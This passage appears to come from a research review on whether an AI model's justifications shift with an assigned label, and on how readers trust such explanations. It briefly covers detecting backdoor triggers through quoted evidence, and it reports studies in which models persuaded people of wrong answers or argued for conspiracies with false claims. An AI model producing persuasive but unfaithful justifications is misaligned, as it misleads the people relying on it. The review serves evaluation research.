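The excess drift formula works with any measure of distance between justifications, and the choice of measure determines what kind of change it can detect. The first three measures below compare texts. The fourth compares the model's confidence in each verdict and is useful alongside them.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Changes in wording and topic | A reversal that changes only a word or two |
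| Entailment or stance | A change in which side the text argues | Different facts cited for the same side |
| Cited evidence | A change in which facts the text selects | A new interpretation of the same fact |
| Label probabilities | A change in confidence, even if the verdict stays the same | A change in reasons that leaves confidence the same |

Embedding distance is the easiest measure to calculate, but it can miss a complete reversal. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" reverses the instruction, yet the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608, or a distance of about 0.02. In the invented example above, two samples from the same prompt were six times as far apart.

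Several embedding models share this problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

This happens partly because reversing a sentence's meaning often takes changing one word, while restating it can replace nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models ranked a paraphrase as closer than a reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time. Embeddings therefore do contain information about which side a text takes, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The test had only ten pairs of each type per task.

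A stance measure addresses this by identifying which verdict a justification supports. Researchers can classify each justification with a language model or with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another. Either method needs to be checked by hand on a sample from the experiment itself. Frias tested how well an entailment model separated faithful rewrites from ones that changed the meaning. It scored 83 percent on one set of texts, where guessing gives 50, but only 53 percent on a set written separately.

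To check whether a model has switched to different facts in support of the same verdict, which stance can't show, a researcher can require exact quotations. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, used this approach to look for hidden triggers in text classifiers. They had the model quote its evidence, discarded any quotation that did not appear word for word in the input, and asked for the label again, first with only the quotations and then with the quotations removed. If the label stays the same with only the quotations and changes without them, the cited facts probably influenced it.

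The distance between two justifications can be measured from their quotations as the share of all cited facts that appear in only one of them. If one justification cites facts 1, 2 and 3 and the other cites facts 3 and 4, they share one fact out of four, so the distance is 0.75. The distance would be 0 if both cited the same facts, even if they drew opposite conclusions from them.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, show what label probabilities can add. They asked Qwen2.5-72B whether a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building meant that the man was outdoors. The model was 99.8 percent confident that the description did not settle the question. They then inserted one word, making the building "greyish", and the model became 93.8 percent confident that he was outdoors. Their measure is total variation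 distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

½ × (|0.938 − 0.002| + |0.061 − 0.998| + |0 − 0|) ≈ 0.94.

Both explanations cited the man's sweeping, the first as inconclusive and the second as a sign that he was outdoors. A measure of cited evidence would have shown little change. The second explanation never mentioned "greyish", so without the probabilities a reader would have had no indication of how much that word mattered.

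### Changed reasons and changed behaviour

A model's justification can change a lot while its behavior stays the same. In the programming experiments in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, over half of the rationales that changed substantially came with code that still passed the original tests. One task was to count the segments in a string, where a segment is a run of "non-space characters". The researchers replaced "characters" with terms such as "phonemes" and "morphemes". One model's rationale mentioned morphemes, but every program still split the string at the spaces. The study calls such changes in rationale "narrative noise".

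The same study had no baseline for how much rationales vary when the prompt stays the same. It reported a rise from 0 to about 0.24 for masked function names, but the 0 is the distance between the first rationale and itself. The researchers took one sample per prompt at temperature 0.7, so two rationales for the unchanged prompt would also have differed. Nobody knows how much of the 0.24 was ordinary variation.

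The opposite design changes the input and tries to keep the answer fixed. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MATCHA. The model answers first and then writes its reasoning. The researchers insert random tokens into the question and replace some of them with tokens chosen to disturb the reasoning but not the answer. Another model then judges whether the reasoning is still correct.

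In one example, DeepSeek-R1-7B had to add 9, 5 and 2 balloons. After the researchers inserted stray text that included "amps-bal", it still answered 16, but its reasoning counted "Amps-bal" as another person with 2 balloons and reached 18. It then wrote that the two totals disagreed.

MATCHA gives a harsher version of the neutral rewording by inserting a few meaningless tokens into the question. If a model's reasoning breaks down under this change, its drift under a label may reflect general fragility instead of a response to the label's meaning. Much of the effect doesn't depend on choosing the tokens carefully. On grade-school mathematics questions that Llama-3-8B had originally answered correctly, MATCHA produced a right answer with wrong reasoning 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.0 percent for random tokens.

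### When the label changes which items remain

MATCHA did not always keep the answer fixed. In the Llama test, the model's answer changed to a wrong one on 46.3 percent of the questions, so the researchers could not count those cases as right answers with either sound or faulty reasoning. The rate of wrong reasoning was 14.7 percent across all questions, but 27 percent across those where the answer stayed right.

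Comparing justifications only when the verdict stays the same loses items in a similar way, and the label partly determines which ones. Wrong labels are most likely to change verdicts on borderline items, where the justification may also be easiest to change. The remaining items are mostly clear ones, on which even an influential label has little effect.

Suppose a test has 60 clear items and 40 borderline ones. Two labels each cause an excess drift of 0.05 on clear items and 0.25 on borderline items when the verdict stays the same. The first label changes no verdicts, so its average is

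(60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.13.

The second changes the verdict on 30 borderline items, which drop out. Its average is

(60 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.25) / 70 ≈ 0.08.

The second label has more influence on the model but appears to cause less drift.

The mix of items can distort other scores too. Siegel and colleagues examine the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the verdict and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a model mentions 80 percent of the words that changed the verdict and 20 percent of those that did not. The correlation is 0.60 if half the words changed the verdict but only 0.41 if one in ten did, even though the model's explanations are equally informative in both cases.

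A test should at least report how many items each label removed. Comparing labels only on items whose verdict stayed the same in every condition is fairer, but the result then applies only to those items. Grouping items by the model's confidence when no label is given can show whether borderline items drift more. Sampling each item several times also keeps more items in the test. If a label changes the verdict on an item 70 percent of the time, five samples still have an 83 percent chance of including at least one with the original verdict.

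The researcher can avoid losing any items by using MATCHA's answer-first format. The prompt supplies a fixed verdict and asks for a justification, and only the separate label changes. This compares M(e | x, y, v) with M(e | x, y′, v) on every item, but the model must defend some verdicts it would not have chosen, and it may write those justifications differently.

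## When a shifting justification is a reason for distrust

A controlled test can show that a label changed a model's reasons. Whether that matters depends on what the reader is using the reasons for. To judge whether a label is right, a reader needs reasons that would have been weaker if it were wrong, while someone studying the model needs reasons that reflect what produced its verdict.

### What a convincing justification is worth

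Suppose a reader thinks a label is 70 percent likely to be right, and then reads a convincing justification for it. How far the reader's confidence should rise depends on how often the model writes convincing texts for right labels and how often it does so for wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(convincing | label right) / P(convincing | label wrong).

In an invented example, a reader is 70 percent confident that a label is right, and the model writes convincing texts for 95 percent of right labels and 90 percent of wrong ones. A convincing text multiplies the reader's odds of 70/30, or 2.33, by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. The new odds are 2.46, so the reader's confidence rises by one percentage point, to about 71 percent. If the model could write convincing texts for only 20 percent of wrong labels, the same text would raise the reader's confidence to about 92 percent.

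With these rates, the reader learns more from a weak justification than from a convincing one. A weak justification is twice as likely for a wrong label (10 percent) as for a right one (5 percent), so it should lower the reader's confidence in the label from 70 to 54 percent. But only 6.5 percent of the justifications would be weak.

A reader may also see a justification for the opposite label. If exactly one label is right, and whether one text is convincing doesn't depend on whether the other is, both are convincing in 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, of cases. This is equally likely whichever label is right, so the reader's confidence should stay at 70 percent. In 14 percent of cases only one text is convincing, which is stronger evidence than a single text seen alone. The reader's confidence then rises to 83 percent if the convincing text supports the favoured label, and falls to 52.5 percent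 if it supports the other.

A shifting justification is a reason for distrust when the model's reasons change with the assigned label but are just as good for wrong labels as for right ones. The amount of drift doesn't matter in this argument, because a model that gave strong reasons for right labels and weak ones for wrong labels would drift a great deal, and its justifications would still be very informative.

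### How readers respond to wrong answers

In an early experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. Some saw only the claim, some also saw an explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, and some saw two such explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar comparison with difficult science and mathematics exam questions. Every participant saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time, and judged whether it was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

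| Study | What readers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Si and colleagues | One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Si and colleagues | Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4 | 45.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer and a case for it | 74.0 | 42.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer and a case for and against | 67.7 | 53.1 |

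Readers who saw a single explanation accepted more of the AI's right answers (74.0 percent, up from 60.4 percent without an explanation) and also more of its wrong ones (58.0 percent, up from 54.2 percent). Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is a little too strong, because the gap between right and wrong answers grew from about 6 points to 16. The figures are also imprecise, since each condition had 25 participants who judged four wrong answers each. With about 100 judgements, even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations on wrong answers could be chance.

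Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, report a larger experiment that asked people directly how good the justifications were. The 308 participants saw difficult questions with prepared answers from a fictitious assistant. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justifications at 5.52 when the explained answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) The ratings are close to the invented example, where a reader's good impression of the text is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

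*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the researchers controlled the label by assigning the model a position to argue for. Students answered questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed some of them with the model. In the first experiment, on the questions students had been least sure about, the model persuaded them 82 percent of the time when its assigned answer was false and 76 percent when it was true. The difference was not statistically significant.

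Readers with some knowledge did better. In the pooled results of two experiments, true positions won 84 percent of the time and false ones 57 percent in the first conversation of each session, which concerned a question the student had answered confidently. The same argument can therefore be informative to a reader who knows something about the question and nearly worthless to one who doesn't, and people mostly ask for explanations when they don't know the answer.

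Much of the persuasion came from the model's reasons, not just the label. In the third experiment, the model disagreed with an answer that the student had given correctly and with high confidence. A message that only named the wrong answer changed 17 percent of students' minds, while a conversation changed 42 percent. The model could answer objections in these conversations, so a fixed paragraph might persuade fewer people.

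Two other studies had different results on whether explanations help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and accuracy did not improve. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations raised agreement with right predictions from 62.5 to 89.2 percent, and the share of wrong predictions that people corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 percent, though that still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. LSAT questions contain the information needed to answer them, so readers may have been able to check each step.

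### Advocacy and testimony

One reply to the argument is that a model told to explain a label is only following an instruction. A lawyer who could argue either side is not lying, and people don't treat a good closing speech as proof of innocence. This reply is right about the model, and the contrastive requirement supports it.

But the reply doesn't help readers who don't know that the text is advocacy. Palod and colleagues got their one-sided explanations by telling DeepSeek V3 to argue for answers that a different model, DeepSeek R1, had produced. In 83 percent of cases, participants said these texts helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for R1's own reasoning.

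Advocacy can also be informative if the advocate has to stick to the facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. When the standard model was free to lie, arguing for a theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the model was told to use only accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. The instruction also cut the share of plainly false claims in the arguments for conspiracies from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. It apparently made it harder to build a good case for the wrong side, as the information argument requires.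 It can't help as much where true facts support both labels, as they do for the bus lanes and the tax claim.

Another reply is that a label can be legitimate evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a 40 percent chance of being true, and the prompt then includes a "true" rating from a fact-checker who is right 90 percent of the time. The rating multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9 (0.9/0.1), from 0.67 to 6, which raises the probability to 86 percent. The model should then change both its verdict and its reasons.

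A model's reliance on a label as testimony is a problem when its justification doesn't disclose it, and the low disclosure rates in hint tests suggest that this happens often. A reader who already knows the fact-checker's rating might then count it twice. Suppose the reader starts out 50 percent confident that a claim is true, and the rating alone justifies 90 percent confidence. If the reader then treats the model's justification as independent evidence that is three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, their confidence rises to 96 percent, although the model may have added only an argument for the fact-checker's conclusion.

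### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue more generally, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that most tests of this kind, which edit a model's input and compare its outputs, measure self-consistency (whether the outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might produce its answers through one internal process and its explanations through another, and an explanation could agree with an answer without describing the process that produced it.

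They also compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely for the same models and data. If the tests all measured one property, their results should have agreed more closely.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, requires no edits to the input. It estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. In a drift test, this could show whether the label's token contributed heavily to the justification but little to the verdict. They call it a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because nobody knows how similar the contributions must be for an explanation to count as faithful.

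Parcalabescu and Frank's objection does not apply to the information argument, because that argument is not about the model's internal process. It depends only on the rates at which convincing texts accompany right and wrong labels. Anyone with a set of cases whose answers are known can measure those rates without examining the model's internals.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

If explanations were merely stories fitted to an answer, they might not help an observer predict what the model would do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answered a question about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer for a similar case that differed in one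 or two features, such as the patient's age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The study used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour.

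Much of that information was not specific to the model, however. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was therefore available from another model that had the same answer and could describe what usually matters in such a case. The remaining advantage was consistent across all five families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

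Between about 6 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

The experiment varied the features of the case but never asked the models to explain an assigned label, so the results don't show whether explanations of an assigned label would be as useful.

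In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models, mainly Qwen3-8B, to predict how their answers would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. In one task, the cue was the text "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question. The training targets always described the model's behaviour before training, but that behaviour shifted somewhat during training. For example, a model might stop following a hint while its training targets still described it as following the hint.

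The trained models tended to describe their current behaviour anyway. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the models' explanations matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time on the hint task, 82 percent on moral judgements of people's stories and 63 percent on refusals. This happened only when training also penalised the models for moving away from their original behaviour. Without the penalty, their explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

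Guo and colleagues also studied the model's internal activity, which partly answers Parcalabescu and Frank's objection. They copied this activity from one prompt into another at many different points. The copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it. The answer and the explanation seem to depend on some of the same computation.

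Removing "Hint: A" changes an assigned label, but the explanations in the study were short statements about how the verdict would change. The study didn't examine whether free-text reasons change with the label. It shows that training can teach a model to report a label's effect on its verdict, which would be useful to anyone reading a justification that omits that effect.

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which predicting a decision and writing a plausible rationale for it doesn't show that a model has explained it. The paper is about models that explain human decisions, not their own, and it reports no experiment. Wang argues that before crediting a model with an explanation, researchers should rule out weaker accounts of what it is doing, including that it is an "outcome-conditioned rationale generator" that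 writes reasons after being told what was decided. Wang suggests swapping the outcome and checking whether the reasons change, which amounts to a test for drift.

The same standard can reasonably apply to a model's account of itself. Other models' explanations are the rival explanations in this comparison, and they helped predict the model's behaviour nearly as well as its own did. This suggests that self-explanations help predict behaviour but reveal only a little that an informed outsider would not have guessed.

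### Checking a single decision

A reviewer deciding whether an automated system was right to deny a refund can use a single justification to learn which facts to check. A misquoted policy, an invented date, or a contradiction is evidence against the decision. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People often missed such errors. They agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent.

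If the facts prove accurate, the reviewer should still give little weight to how persuasive the text is. Links to sources may be more useful. Adding them to a wrong answer that had no explanation lowered agreement with it from 78.2 to 68.2 percent, although the drop was smaller when the answer also had an explanation.

A reviewer who has one justification for "deny" and another for "approve" can compare them. Si and colleagues found that readers most often chose the side with the stronger case. Sometimes GPT-3.5 failed to argue for its assigned side, so both texts reached the same answer, and readers went with that answer. A model's failure to make a case for one label is useful information. If both cases are strong, the texts can't settle the matter, and the reviewer should go back to the original evidence.

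Pairs also have a cost, because they make readers doubt right answers. If q is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, the figures from Si and colleagues imply that two explanations beat one when

73(1 − q) + 56q > 87(1 − q) + 35q,

which means when q is above 40 percent. The figures from Palod and colleagues give a threshold of 36 percent. Their test made half the answers wrong, which favoured the pair. For a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, showing a pair for every decision would probably reduce the number of right judgements. The calculation assumes that readers behave the same way at any error rate, and it counts both kinds of mistake equally. If letting a wrong decision through is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the first threshold falls to about 6 percent. A sensible policy might therefore be to request pairs for appeals and close calls.

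Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students talked to an assistant that was wrong four times in a row. In the next conversation, it persuaded 21 percent of the students who had learned the right answer each time and 48 percent of those who had not. A reviewer who never hears which denials were later overturned has little chance of learning how far to trust the justifications.

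### Auditing a model by its reasons

A developer usually cares more about what the model relies on than about the right answer to any one case. A single justification gives the developer a hypothesis to test. If the model's justification for denying a refund is that the guest sent no photograph, the developer can add a photograph and see whether the model's confidence in the denial falls.

If a developer prompts a model to argue for opposite labels on the same case, two convincing justifications show only that the model can argue both ways. With many such pairs from cases with known answers, the developer can measure how often the model writes a convincing justification for the right label and how often it does so for a wrong one. If the two rates are close, the product should not present the model's justifications as support for its decisions.

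A shifting justification can be a reason for distrust when the prompts instruct the model to give its own verdict and ignore the label. Suppose the model denies a refund under both labels, but its explanation cites a missing photograph under one and a late complaint under the other. If the explanations differ more than they would across repeated runs and harmless rewordings of the prompt, the label has influenced the reasons given, and an explanation that omits the label is incomplete.

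That still doesn't prove either reason is false, because the label may have changed what the model relied on. The developer can add the photograph under both labels and compare the drop in confidence. If confidence falls mainly under the label where the model cited the photograph, the justification reflected a change in how the model decided. If confidence barely moves under either label, the photograph probably had little to do with the denial, and the developer has good grounds to distrust that reason.
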